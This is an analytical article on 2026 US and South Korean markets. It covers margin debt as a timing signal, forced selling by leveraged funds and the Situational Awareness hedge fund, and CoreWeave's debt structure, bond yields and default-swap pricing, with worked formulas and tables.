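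Economists had earlier debated whether limits on margin loans make the market calmer. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the Federal Reserve sets the share of a purchase that investors may borrow (Federal Reserve, 2007). It changed this limit more than 20 times up to 1974 and has left it at 50% since. In 1990 the economist Gikas Hardouvelis reported that share prices had swung less when investors could borrow less. David Hsieh and Merton Miller replied that year that this result came from flawed statistics, and that changes in the limit had no convincing effect on volatility.

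Hsieh and Miller found that higher margin requirements reduced margin lending. If less lending did not make the market calmer, margin debt is probably not a major cause of ordinary price swings. The test can't be repeated on recent data because the requirement has not changed for 50 years.

Lenders' behaviour may be more informative, because lenders seem to have expected trouble before the crash of 1929. Deuskar and colleagues cite research by Peter Rappoport and Eugene White, who found that before the crash brokers' lenders raised the interest rate on margin loans and made borrowers put up more of their own money.

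### Ciana's argument about slowing growth

Paul Ciana, a technical strategist at Bank of America, made a narrower claim than Williams in a note on Friday 23 October. Technical strategists forecast from patterns in prices and similar data. EconoTimes, relaying a CNBC report, summarised his note as saying that earlier market peaks came when borrowing cooled after extreme growth. Ehsan (2026), in *Wall Street's Borrowing Binge Is Slowing*, wrote that this pattern had come before every major peak since 2000.

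The 2026 figures fit the pattern, with annual growth in margin debt slowing from 53.7% in May to 31.4% in September. In a separate analysis, Bank of America ranked the May figure fourth highest since 1998, behind 2000, 2007 and 2021. The S&P 500 set its record about four months after growth peaked and was in a correction within four weeks of Ciana's note.

But those are the same three crashes as in Williams's list, so the two arguments are not independent evidence.

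Annual growth in margin debt also has to slow after every surge, because the debt is then compared with a higher level from a year earlier. To keep annual growth at 53.7%, margin debt would have had to reach about $1.73 trillion by September, about $250 billion more than it did. The slowdown was therefore almost certain once the surge was a year old, whatever investors thought about the market.

Ciana's claim would be useful mainly for timing a fall, but the gap between the peak in margin debt growth and the market's peak has varied widely. By the Federal Reserve's measure, annual growth peaked in the same quarter as the market in 2000 and about six months before it in 2021. The 1986 peak in growth came 17 months before the market's. Growth also peaked at 50% in mid-2003, more than four years before the bull market ended.

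Commentators disagree about whether a fall in margin debt is a warning sign. Duprey wrote that a slight decline from the June peak would be a good sign if share prices held, since investors would be reducing their risk gradually. The analysts in 证券时报 saw the same decline, in July, as a possible sign that the bubble was bursting.

It is easy to mistake a temporary dip in margin debt for the start of a lasting decline. In spring 2026, Convex's *FINRA Margin Debt vs S&P 500 (SPY)* said that margin debt had peaked in January at $1.279 trillion, and compared the decline in February and March with the one before the 2022 bear market. Margin debt then rose by another $281 billion to its June peak. By October, the S&P 500 was about 9% above its late-April record of 7,165.

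Publication delays make a real peak almost as hard to act on. June's total could look like a peak only after FINRA published July's lower total, about seven weeks later. Advisor Perspectives tracks margin debt minus customers' cash. This measure peaked six months before the S&P 500's highest month-end close in 2000, four months before it in 2007 and 2018, two months before it in 2021, and in the same month in 2025. A seven-week delay would have used up most of the lead in 2021, and there was no lead in 2025. Advisor Perspectives concludes that there have been too few episodes to treat the latest reading as a leading indicator of a major sell-off.

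Ciana also allowed for a different outcome, since the S&P 500 has usually risen after midterm elections unless serious risks were growing. The index fell in the weeks after the November 2026 midterms, which fits the gloomier reading, but on 4 December it was only 6.7% below its record. If it closes above about 7,820 before it falls into a bear market, October will not have been the peak, and the slowdown in borrowing will have been either a signal that came years too early, as in 2003, or simply wrong, like Convex's call.

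## How to look for forced selling

Margin debt is a poor guide to when a fall will begin, but borrowing can make a fall worse once it has started, because it can lead to forced selling. Forced sales are those that a loan agreement or a fund's own rules require when prices drop, whatever the seller thinks of the shares. A forced seller usually has to sell more as the price falls, even when an ordinary seller might decide the shares are cheap and stop.

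Nobody publishes a count of forced sales, so investors have to infer them. Forced sellers often trade at predictable times of day, and they sell what they own even if the bad news is about something else. Prices also tend to rebound once the forced selling ends. Each of these signs can have other causes, so a convincing case needs several of them together, or a named borrower and lender.

### Borrowers and their lenders

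*His Brokerage Account May Have Margin Turned On* (Beren, 2026) warns that a margin account may let the broker sell the customer's holdings without asking first, and that some firms turn margin on automatically. Outsiders can rarely identify these forced sales because they reach the market as ordinary orders, mixed in with those of people selling out of fear.

Hedge funds borrow from prime brokers, the bank units that also hold the funds' securities. The funds negotiate terms and can borrow far more than the 50% of the purchase price that Regulation T allows in an ordinary margin account.

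In July, Situational Awareness, an AI-focused hedge fund run by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, made the clearest forced sale of 2026. The fund had borrowed about $3 or more for every dollar of its own, from lenders including Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citigroup, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, which retold a Wall Street Journal reconstruction.

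A fund that borrows $3 for every $1 of capital holds $4 of shares. If the shares fall 10%, it has $3.60 of shares and 60 cents of capital. To get back to four times its capital, it has to sell $1.20 of shares, a third of what remains. *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026) reported that the prime brokers of Aschenbrenner's fund were already marketing its positions to buyers. By then, four of the fund's largest holdings from the first quarter, including Micron and CoreWeave, had each lost more than 35% during July.

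Twenty minutes before US trading opened on 30 July, the hedge fund Situational Awareness signed a deal to sell shares to Citadel, Ken Griffin's investment firm. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) reported that Citadel took only the shares that the fund had bought with borrowed money. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) reported that Citadel got a discount and that the fund's holdings shrank from $45 billion at their July peak to about $10 billion. The fund's investors lost 65% over the third quarter, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*.

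This was clearly forced selling. The fund faced margin calls and a deadline, its lenders were known, and shares in its portfolio rose that day after news of the sale got out. Someone watching trading volume might still have missed it, because the fund sold in one private deal before the market opened.

The sale may also account for part of the $85 billion drop in FINRA's July total. A trade on 30 July would normally settle on the 31st, the last business day of the month. But some of the fund's borrowing may have been through derivatives, which FINRA doesn't count.

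### The daily trade of a leveraged fund

Leveraged funds are easier to analyse because anyone can calculate the trades they have to make. A fund designed to return three times an index's daily move needs exposure worth three times its assets at the start of every day. After the index falls, the fund's exposure is more than three times its remaining assets, so it must sell some.

Let A be the fund's assets, L its multiple and r the index's move that day (negative if it falls). The fund starts the day with exposure of LA.

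- After the move, its exposure is LA(1 + r).
- Its assets are now A(1 + Lr), because it has gained or lost L times the move.
- For the next day it needs exposure of L times those assets, or LA(1 + Lr).

The trade is the difference between the exposure it needs and the exposure it has:

LA(1 + Lr) − LA(1 + r) = A × L(L − 1) × r

If a three-times fund has $100 million in assets and its index falls 5%, its exposure drops from $300 million to $285 million and its assets drop to $85 million. Its exposure should be three times its assets, or $255 million, so it sells $30 million. The formula gives the same answer, $100 million × 6 × 5% = $30 million.

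A three-times fund sells three times as much as a two-times fund of the same size, because L(L − 1) is 6 instead of 2. For the hedge fund in the earlier example, where L = 4, the same formula gives sales of 12 × 10% = $1.20 for each dollar of capital. A hedge fund may find cash or bargain with its lenders, but a leveraged fund has to rebalance that day. Funds that bet against an index also sell after it falls, because their assets have grown and they need a larger bet.

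Most of this trading happens near the close, when the fund knows roughly how far the index has moved. The fund usually holds derivatives rather than shares. The bank on the other side of the contract typically owns shares as a hedge and sells them when the fund cuts its exposure.

All of this works in reverse when prices rise. The fund then has to buy, which helps to push a rally further.

### The build-up in June 2026

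The assets of these funds rose from about $115 billion on 30 March to more than $220 billion on 3 June, according to FactSet figures in an earlier article by 华尔街见闻. Alexander Altmann, an analyst at Barclays, estimated that the funds had bought about $300 billion of derivatives since late March, and called them the market's biggest source of forced selling. Some of that buying did not depend on new investors, because the formula makes the funds buy whenever the index rises.

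Direxion's three-times semiconductor fund gained about 700% between late March and late June, but lost 31% on 5 June alone. That loss implies its index fell about 10% that day, so for every $1 billion in assets it held that morning, the fund had to sell roughly $600 million of exposure to return to three-times leverage.

Lenders were becoming more cautious too. On 15 June Morgan Stanley warned that buyers of US shares were relying on borrowed money more than ever before, and that borrowing was getting scarcer and more expensive. It cited a futures contract whose price implies the cost of financing a holding in the S&P 500. That cost had reached 140 basis points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight loans. Apart from the usual year-end jumps, this was the largest gap since December 2020.

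New York Fed data showed the same demand from the lenders' side. The large dealers that trade directly with the Fed were financing a record $223 billion of shares in the week to 3 June.

Charles Schwab tightened its margin requirements that month and sent margin calls to customers whose borrowing exceeded the new limits. A borrower can therefore face a forced sale even when prices have not moved. Despite Schwab's stricter rules, total margin debt ended June at a record.

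Morgan Stanley also pointed out that peaks in the financing spread had often coincided with peaks in the S&P 500. Chip shares fell sharply in July, but the index reached a record in October, so the warning was almost four months early as a timing signal for the whole market.

### South Korea's 10% fall

South Korea had the same conditions in a more concentrated form. Its main share index, the KOSPI, had risen 87% in 2026, led by the memory-chip makers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix. On a Tuesday in late June it fell 10%, which triggered an automatic trading halt. It recovered much of the loss over the next two sessions, but another plunge that Friday triggered a second halt.

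The first fall followed worries about plans to expand memory-chip production and talk of a tax on unrealised gains, so leverage did not start it. But leveraged funds on Samsung and SK Hynix very likely deepened it, because trading connected with them had at one point equalled half of the two shares' average daily volume. Lee Chan-jin, the head of South Korea's financial regulator, said publicly that he regretted not stopping the launch of funds that magnify a single share's moves. Small investors made up about 92% of these funds' holders.

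Margin calls explain that Tuesday's selling less well. The Chinese investment bank CICC estimated that borrowers in South Korea would start to get them after their holdings fell by 16% to 36%. Some shares surely fell more than the index, and some borrowers could withstand only a smaller fall, but many would not have got a margin call after a 10% drop. Leveraged funds, by contrast, start selling after any fall.

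The episode shows the danger of concentration more than the danger of large debts. Leveraged funds make up a smaller part of the US market, which is much larger, but they are also concentrated in chip and technology shares.

### What happened on 5 November

The best US evidence of forced selling comes from Thursday 5 November, two weeks before the worst of the correction. Morgan Stanley's derivatives team estimated that leveraged funds had to sell $57 billion of US shares that day, the most since the data began in 2007, 金融界 reported.

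The formula makes this figure believable. If the funds still had about $220 billion, split evenly between two-times and three-times products, a one-day fall of about 6.5% in the shares and indexes they track would lead to $57 billion of sales. A fall that large would be extreme for the broad market but plausible for chip shares.

Small investors also sold, but on a completely different scale. Morgan Stanley ranked their sales in the first 90 minutes as the second largest since 2016. One would expect brokers to act on the previous day's losses during that period, but investors who had worried overnight might also sell then. With less than an hour of trading left, small investors had sold a net $338 million of individual shares, according to Vanda Research figures in International Business Times' *Retail Investors Dumped Stocks As Wall Street Crashed* (2026). They then bought more than $100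 million in the last ten minutes and ended the day with net sales of $151 million. People facing a margin call would not usually buy again the same afternoon, although the buyers may well have been different people from the sellers.

US hedge funds that bet on some shares and against others cut their net leverage by five percentage points in a single session, to 42%, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity risk at fastest pace in a decade*. Net leverage is a fund's bets on rising prices minus its bets on falling prices, as a share of its capital. Morgan Stanley counted the drop as the fifth-largest in one day since 2010.

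That week's record selling by leveraged funds did not set off a spiral, and the S&P 500 was back near its record high by the end of the following week.

### Were hedge funds forced to sell?

Hedge funds kept selling after 5 November. By the weekend after the crash of 20 November, they had cut their leverage to its lowest in five years, according to Goldman Sachs's traders. Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund leverage hits five-year low amid AI selloff* relayed the traders' comments from a Bloomberg report.

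Most of the hedge funds' selling looks voluntary, unlike the selling forced by margin calls in July. A fund with net leverage of 42% loses only about 4% of its capital when the whole market falls 10%, if its bets move with the market. Long-short funds were also still up about 7% for the year on 23 November, down from about 17% at midyear, according to Goldman figures in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity exposure for fifth week as inflows hit $150bn*. Vincent Lin of Goldman said the weaker returns had made managers less willing to take risks as the year-end approached. A manager who wants to keep a 7% gain has a strong reason to sell without a margin call from a bank.

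Averages can hide a fund in serious trouble, of course. Situational Awareness was borrowing heavily while many of its rivals were not.

The rule-driven selling is easier to identify. Commodity trading advisers, funds that mostly buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling, sold an estimated $57 billion of shares in the month before 23 November. (The leveraged funds' one-day figure is the same by coincidence.) They were following their computer models, not responding to lenders. By then they had a net bet of $19 billion against US shares, and Goldman estimated from its own models that most of their US selling was over.

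### Other traces in October and November

Margin debt fell only slightly in October, as Mark reported, so there was no mass repayment before the steepest losses. The November total will be a better test of forced selling.

**Financing costs.** Banks were still lending freely as the correction began. Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund demand for leverage drives Wall Street equities revenue* reported in October that hedge funds' demand for loans, partly to buy AI shares, had lifted the largest banks' revenue from share trading and financing to records. June's high costs had therefore not stopped the lending. The reason for a change in the spread matters more than its direction. If the spread falls while hedge funds are cutting back, borrowers are probably leaving. If it jumps while they are cutting back, that would suggest banks are withdrawing credit, which is far more dangerous.

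**Fund flows.** Investors put $177.6 billion into US-listed share funds in November while the S&P 500 fell 3.1%, according to TD Securities figures in *U.S. ETF inflows hit $202B for second straight month* (Randall, 2026). TD Securities cautioned that some of this was not new money, because investors also sell individual shares and move the proceeds into funds, sometimes to claim a tax loss. Even so, the inflows make it unlikely that investors in general were pulling out of shares.

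When investors are desperate for cash, they also sell safe assets, because those still fetch a good price. They did not do this on any large scale in November. Treasury funds took in $13.1 billion, and bonds cushioned the losses on shares (Paoli, 2026, *ETFs Felt the Sting of Nvidia’s Volatility in November*). Investors withdrew $1.5 billion from gold funds and $8 billion from crypto funds, but bitcoin was plunging at the time, so its owners had other reasons to sell.

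**Volatility.** The VIX, which uses option prices to estimate how much the S&P 500 will swing, rose to almost 36, its highest in 19 months. That level corresponds to typical daily moves of a little over 2%. The VIX is a good gauge of fear, but it doesn't show who is selling.

Correlation is a more useful sign of forced selling. When investors have to raise cash quickly, they sell everything they hold, so shares that normally move independently start to fall together. Morgan Stanley saw the first signs of this on 5 November. But *Retail capitulates with biggest day of selling in 2026* (Kawa, 2026) pointed out that options prices still implied low correlations among S&P 500 shares after the 8.6% loss in the week ending 20 November. Nvidia alone accounted for about 4 percentage points of the index's fall of more than 11% from its peak. It had lost its chief executive and faced an accounting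 inquiry, so its shareholders had reason to sell even without margin calls.

Kawa found no single piece of news that explained the week, and suggested that selling had begun to lead to more selling as investors tried to avoid Aschenbrenner's fate. Another possible explanation is that investors sold other shares to raise cash for Anthropic's record $119.5 billion share sale. Kawa doubted this because the worst losses came on the Thursday and Friday, when buyers should already have raised the money.

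Customers of the broker Robinhood, which owns Kawa's publication, Sherwood News, made their second-largest net purchases ever on Thursday 19 November. On Friday they sold more individual shares than on any other day of 2026. Some who had bought on Thursday with borrowed money may have been forced to sell. But Robinhood's customers as a group kept buying Nvidia, the share most likely to have caused their margin calls, at more than twice the pace of any earlier period.

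The following week's rebound is also inconclusive. A rebound would be expected after forced selling, but this one began when Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, good news that could have raised prices by itself.

There is therefore solid evidence of mechanical selling by leveraged and trend-following funds, mainly in technology shares, but only weak evidence of widespread margin calls.

### Buying the fall at three times the exposure

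Many investors responded to the losses by buying leveraged funds. They put $5.2 billion into ProShares' three-times Nasdaq-100 fund in November, when it was more than 43% below its peak, according to The Culled Criterion's *The AI Boom Now Has Two Markets. Only One Is Flashing Red*. The site produces its articles with AI and says it has not verified its figures, so these numbers need some corroboration.

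The loss, at least, is plausible. The Nasdaq-100 was 19.8% below its peak on 20 November, and a fund that triples the index's daily moves would lose roughly half its value in such a fall. A rally then recovered some of the loss.

Investors also put about $2.7 billion into Direxion's three-times leveraged chip fund in the week to 20 November, according to EconoTimes' *SOXL Draws $2.7 Billion as Traders Seek Leveraged Chip Exposure* (2026). Small investors in South Korea had been among the fund's keenest buyers. In *Eric Balchunas Says Dip Buyers Keep Piling Into an Nvidia Fund*, FitzGerald (2026) described inflows into a two-times leveraged Nvidia fund that had lost 47% in a month.

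New money softens forced selling because the fund has to invest it at the full multiple. If investors add F dollars, the fund's trade becomes

A × L(L − 1) × r + L × F

In the earlier example, $10 million of new money cancels the whole $30 million sale. The table continues the example through a second 5% fall, with no further inflow.

| Three-times fund, $ million | No new money | $10 million added on day one |
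|---|---|---|
| Exposure sold on day one | 30.0 | 0 |
| Assets at the end of day one | 85.0 | 95.0 |
| Exposure carried into day two | 255.0 | 285.0 |
| Exposure sold on day two | 25.5 | 28.5 |
| Exposure left after day two | 216.8 | 242.3 |

The inflow roughly halves the fund's selling over the two days. But the fund sells more on the second day than it would have without the inflow, and it ends up with about $25 million more exposure that a further fall would force it to cut.

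The $5.2 billion that reportedly went into the fund in November bought $15.6 billion of exposure to the Nasdaq-100. While that money is still worth $5.2 billion, each 5% fall in the index will require about $1.6 billion of extra sales, unless new buyers absorb them. The fund had reportedly attracted money for seven weeks in a row. If holders withdraw during a fall, they add to the selling. In the example, if $10 million had left on the first day instead of arriving, the fund's sales would have risen from $30 million to $60 million.

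## What CoreWeave's bonds and default swaps say

NOWnews also warned about AI bonds. CoreWeave is the most financially stressed of the large AI borrowers, and by late November its bonds traded at about three-quarters of their face value. Prior (2026) reported in *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* that the price of CoreWeave's default swaps hit a record 1,314 basis points on 25 November.

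Prices like these are a sign of distress. But 68% is too high to use as a forecast of default, and the bond yields apply only to the riskiest part of CoreWeave's debt.

### A business that spends before it earns

CoreWeave fills data centres with Nvidia's chips and rents out the computing power, mostly under multi-year contracts. At the end of September it had $132.5 billion of signed contracts still to fulfil, up from $104 billion in June, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $3.66 billion, 168% more than a year earlier.

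CoreWeave has to buy the chips before it can rent them out. It planned to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, almost three times its expected revenue. It borrowed most of the difference. Its debt rose from $35.6 billion at the end of June to $46.9 billion three months later.

CoreWeave lost $709 million in the third quarter. Its interest expense was $846 million, about 23% of revenue and four times its operating income. Management expected interest of at least $1.05 billion in the fourth quarter, and its forecasts implied adjusted operating income of at most $847 million, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Customers' advance payments of $2.1 billion exceeded the company's total operating cash flow for the third quarter.

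CoreWeave also depends heavily on a few very large customers. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had committed more than $35 billion in total, about a quarter of CoreWeave's September backlog. If a customer of that size cut back or paid late, CoreWeave's lenders would face a greater risk of losses.

### Who gets paid first

CoreWeave's lenders have different claims. The June figures in this table come from Huxiu's *CoreWeave债券收益率逼近15%引发AI算力股大跌，融资扩张模式承压* (2026). The September figures add the changes that *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found in the company's quarterly report. The rows don't add up exactly because of rounding and accounting adjustments.

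| Debt, $ billion | 30 June 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans tied to particular customer deals | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| Parent company's senior and convertible notes | 16.6 | 20.8 |
| Equipment and supplier financing | 5.1 | about 7.8 |
| Revolving credit line | 0 | 1.2 |
| Total | 35.6 | 46.9 |

For a big contract, CoreWeave usually sets up a subsidiary that borrows money, buys chips from CoreWeave and collects the customer's payments. Those payments go to the subsidiary's lenders first, and CoreWeave gets what is left.

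The newest of these deal loans covers at most 70% of the equipment's cost. The parent must provide the rest, and it also pays the overheads, the suppliers' credit and the interest on its own bonds. It guarantees most of the deal loans, so creditors could pursue it for $41.6 billion of the $46.9 billion.

The bonds in the headlines are unsecured debts of the parent company. Bondholders have no direct claim on any chips or customer contracts, and depend on the money that reaches the parent after the deal lenders have been paid.

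This is why CoreWeave can borrow at very different rates. Earlier in 2026, it announced an $8.5 billion deal loan that was rated investment grade, with part of it at a fixed rate of about 5.9% (CoreWeave, 2026). In November it was discussing another loan backed by customer contracts, at 7% to 7.5%, while its unsecured bonds yielded about twice as much. The average cost of all its debt was 7.9%, far below the headline yield of 15% or more.

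Some of the terms that protect the deal lenders make the bonds riskier. Cape Fear Advisors found that one loan's repayment schedule stays the same even if the customer's contract shrinks, unless the lenders agree to change it. Any shortfall then has to come from elsewhere, most likely the parent. Another loan, for $2.6 billion, lasts about five years, but the contracts behind it average three. CoreWeave said this showed that lenders were confident in demand for its chips. It also means that CoreWeave has to keep those customers or find new ones before it has repaid the loan.

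CoreWeave's main bonds fall due in 2031 and 2032, but the company must make large debt repayments well before then. The principal due in 2027 rose from $6.2 billion to $11.0 billion in the third quarter. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 43% to 62% of that $11.0 billion, or roughly $5 billion to $7 billion, falls outside the deal loans.

### What a yield of 16% means

A bond's price is the value today of all the payments it promises. CoreWeave's 2032 bond pays 9.625% a year, or $4.8125 every six months for each $100 of face value. If y is the yield and n is the number of half-yearly payments left, then

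price = 4.8125 × [1 − (1 + y/2)^−n] ÷ (y/2) + 100 × (1 + y/2)^−n

The first part is the value of the interest payments and the second is the value of the final $100. With five and a half years left, n is 11. At a yield of 16%, the interest is worth $34.36 and the final repayment $42.89, so the price is about $77.

| Yield | Price per $100 of face value |
|---|---|
| 9.625% | 100.0 |
| 12% | 90.6 |
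| 15% | 80.3 |
| 16% | 77.2 |
| 18% | 71.5 |

Someone who paid $100 in June and sold at $77 in November lost $23, less a few dollars of interest, but CoreWeave still owed the same $9.625 a year. A higher yield on its existing bonds doesn't cost the company anything until it needs to sell new ones.

CoreWeave needed to sell new bonds. Senior and convertible notes provided $14.5 billion of the $25.9 billion in debt it added in the first nine months of 2026. At 16% interest, every $1 billion of new bonds would cost $160 million a year instead of about $96 million.

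Higher interest rates across the economy explain only part of the fall in price. On 14 October, after a report of high inflation, the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly rose above 5.30% (Phillips and Peck, *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, 2026). The average junk-rated bond yielded 8.41% that day, the highest in 18 months (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise*, 2026). CoreWeave's 2032 bond yielded more than 15%, so most of the gap between its yield and that of government bonds was specific to CoreWeave or companies like it.

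### Two bonds that reports often confuse

Many articles mention "the CoreWeave bond", but the yields they quote come from two different ones.

- **The 2031 bond** pays 9.75% and matures on 1 October 2031. CoreWeave sold $2.75 billion of it in April, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.75 Billion Notes Offerings* (2026). Buyers of the last $1 billion paid 102% of face value, as CoreWeave announced, for a yield of about 9.3%.
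- **The 2032 bond** pays 9.625% and matures on 15 July 2032. CoreWeave sold $1.25 billion of it in June, along with €2 billion of bonds in euros at 8.5%.

CoreWeave said it was selling the 2032 bond at face value, which makes the yield at issue equal to the interest rate of 9.625%. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), relaying Reuters, gives the yield as 9.675%, a difference too small to matter.

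CoreWeave also has $3.5 billion of convertible notes due in 2032, which pay only 1.75%. The rate is low because holders can exchange the notes for shares, so their yield doesn't indicate the cost of ordinary debt.

Lenders had been optimistic in the spring. Early in June the data centre developer Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds at 7%, compared with 10% the previous November, to pay for a site for CoreWeave (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). Lenders' mood changed abruptly on 13 and 14 October.

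Phillips and Peck could not find one clear trigger for the October selling. John Atkins of the research firm PitchBook told them that investors were worried about speculative debt that borrowers would have to refinance at very high rates. The next day the 2031 bond's yield briefly rose above 16%, a figure that EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026) also took from Reuters.

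CNBC reported on 6 November that the yield on the 2032 bond had also passed 16%. According to Owen (2026), *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt*, the report linked the rise to new political obstacles to data centres. Four days later, Seyfferth (2026), in *CoreWeave-Anleihe rentiert mit mehr als 16 Prozent*, also put the yield above 16%.

| 2026 | Yield on the 2031 bond | Yield on the 2032 bond |
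|---|---|---|
| April | 9.3% (last $1 billion sold) | – |
| June | – | 9.625% |
| 14 October | – | above 15% |
| 15 October | above 16%, briefly | – |
| 6 November | – | above 16% |
| Late November | about 18% | – |

The yield on CoreWeave's 2032 bond rose by about one percentage point between mid-October and early November, and the 2031 bond's yield rose by up to two points between mid-October and late November. The popular account of a rise from 15% to 16% and then 18% combines readings from both bonds, and on the published figures neither bond's yield rose that much.

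At the same price of $77, the 2031 bond yields about 16.7% and the 2032 bond about 16.1%, because a buyer of the 2031 bond gets the $23 gain at maturity sooner.

### From a swap price to a chance of default

To turn the record price, 13.14% of the insured sum a year, into a probability, suppose that the company defaults at a steady annual rate h, and that creditors then recover a share R of what it owes them. For every dollar insured, the seller of the swap expects to pay out h × (1 − R) a year. The seller breaks even if the annual price, s, is the same:

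s = h × (1 − R), so h = s ÷ (1 − R)

The chance that the company survives for five years is exp(−5h), which gives

chance of default within five years = 1 − exp(−5s ÷ (1 − R))

Traders usually assume a recovery of 40%. The annual default rate is then 0.1314 ÷ 0.6, or 21.9%, and the probability of default within five years is about 66.5%. Prior's 68% probably comes from a slightly different pricing model.

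The answer depends a lot on the assumed recovery. The table compares the record with the price of about 1,100 basis points in mid-October.

| Share recovered after default | Default probability at 1,100 basis points | At 1,314 basis points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.3% | 48.2% |
| 20% | 49.7% | 56.0% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 66.5% |
| 60% | 74.7% | 80.7% |

A higher recovery makes default look more likely because this calculation holds the price of the swap fixed. If each default costs the seller less, defaults have to be more frequent to justify the same price.

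A 40% recovery rate may well be too high for CoreWeave, since the deal lenders have first claim on the chips and contracts. If unsecured creditors expected to recover only 20%, the same price would imply a 56% chance of default.

All of these numbers also assume that sellers charge only enough to break even. In practice they charge more, because CoreWeave would probably default when other AI investments were losing money too. If the true five-year chance of default were 40%, for example, a seller would break even at about 610 basis points, and the other 700 or so would be payment for bearing risk.

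Few swaps on CoreWeave trade, which makes the price even less reliable. Banks and funds that hold its debt want protection, and a handful of urgent buyers can push up the price when few investors are willing to sell it. The 66.5% is better read as an upper estimate than as the market's forecast. Even so, swaps on a company that lenders considered safe would cost far less. On 6 November, insurance on CoreWeave's debt cost about eight times as much as insurance on Nvidia's.

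The swap price is consistent with the 18% yield, which needs checking because Prior's article appeared in a foreign-affairs journal and not a financial publication. Buying the bond and a swap on it removes most of the default risk, so the remaining yield should be close to that of a government bond. Subtracting the 13.14% swap price from the 18% yield leaves about 4.9%, which is plausible given that ten-year government yields reached 5.30% in the autumn.

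### Nvidia's money and Nvidia's crisis

Nvidia sells chips to CoreWeave and is also a shareholder. It bought $2 billion of new CoreWeave shares in early 2026. Nvidia has also invested in other customers, which use that money and borrowed money to buy more of its chips. The Federal Reserve calls this circular financing, according to *Nvidia's financing pullback puts the AI debt boom in the spotlight* (Mark, 2026).

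Two billion dollars is small compared with the $25.9 billion that CoreWeave added to its debt in nine months, but a company can borrow much more than its shareholders put in. If lenders finance 70% of the equipment, $2 billion covers the other 30% of a $6.7 billion purchase. Shareholders also take losses before bondholders do.

Some lenders may also have assumed that Nvidia would rescue such an important customer. While the bonds were falling, Mark (2026) reported in *CoreWeave 2031 bonds yield past 16 percent* that Huang had said in mid-October that he did not expect to provide a bailout.

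When Huang left Nvidia in November, investors began to doubt that his successors would keep financing neoclouds. Mark wrote on 17 November that CoreWeave's bonds had plunged, with yields close to 15%, and that convertible bonds of Nebius, another neocloud, had fallen to 70 cents on the dollar. The article describes investors' fear that Nvidia would pull back but gives no case in which it withdrew money, although the headline mentions a "financing pullback".

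The published yields do not show that Huang's departure from Nvidia had done lasting damage to CoreWeave's bonds by 17 November. The 2032 bond already yielded more than 16% on 6 and 10 November. The reported yield was about 15% on 11 November, the day after CoreWeave's results, and still close to 15% on 17 November. However, neither of the later reports names the bond, and the bonds may have recovered and fallen again between those dates.

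The worst prices came later, during and after the market's fall on 19 and 20 November. The swap price reached its record high on the 25th, two days after Nvidia reinstated Huang. If the loss of Nvidia's backing had been the main worry, the swaps should have become cheaper when he returned. Lenders were more likely reacting to the wider fall in AI shares and to CoreWeave's need for money.

### CoreWeave's answer and the case for buying

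Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, told staff in a memo on 14 October that markets sometimes misunderstand new kinds of technology company. When CoreWeave reported its results on 10 November, it said it would sell no more unsecured debt through 2027 at current yields, and did not need to. It said deal loans would cover 70% to 100% of the cost of equipment, and customers would pay about $9 billion in advance over the next three months.

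Advance payments are the best part of this plan, because CoreWeave pays no interest on them. But it still has to deliver the computing power, and it has already spent the money it would otherwise have received later. The company can also sell up to 35 million new shares, but at the recent price of $44.15 they would raise only about $1.5 billion, half of what they would have raised at the end of September.

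On CNBC the next day, an interviewer asked Intrator why CoreWeave was not buying back its own bonds at yields of about 15%. "I can deploy the capital at a higher rate of return," he replied, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave CEO says he can beat 15% bond yields* (2026). That may be true of new chips while computing power is scarce. But a company with little cash to spare for buybacks would be expected to give the same answer, and CoreWeave spent $7.5 billion more than it took in during the quarter.

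An investor could reasonably buy the bonds at these prices. The 2032 bond costs $77 and pays $9.625 a year. If CoreWeave defaults after four years and creditors recover 40%, the investor gets $38.50 in interest and $40 in recovery, for a total of $78.50, slightly more than the purchase price. If it defaults after two years, the total is only $59.25. A buyer can therefore break even if CoreWeave defaults before 2032, as long as it first gets through the heavy repayments of 2027 and some time beyond.

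Rising prices gave buyers some encouragement. Management said it had raised prices by about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, and that even older chips rented for 30% to 50% more than in the second quarter. One of the main fears about neoclouds is that their chips will lose value before the debts are paid off. These prices are evidence against that, but they could fall again once more data centres open.

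Well-known investors' purchases of CoreWeave shares in the third quarter are weaker evidence. Cathie Wood's ARK Invest increased its holding by 58%, and David Tepper's Appaloosa by 13%. Shares can gain far more than a bond if the company succeeds, and the filings show holdings on 30 September, before CoreWeave's shares lost 49%. George Soros's fund more than doubled its holding but also owned options that would gain if the shares fell.

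Bond investors sounded more cautious. John Han of F/m Investments, which holds CoreWeave's unsecured bonds in a fund, told Reuters in October that the firm was reassessing its exposure to AI infrastructure.

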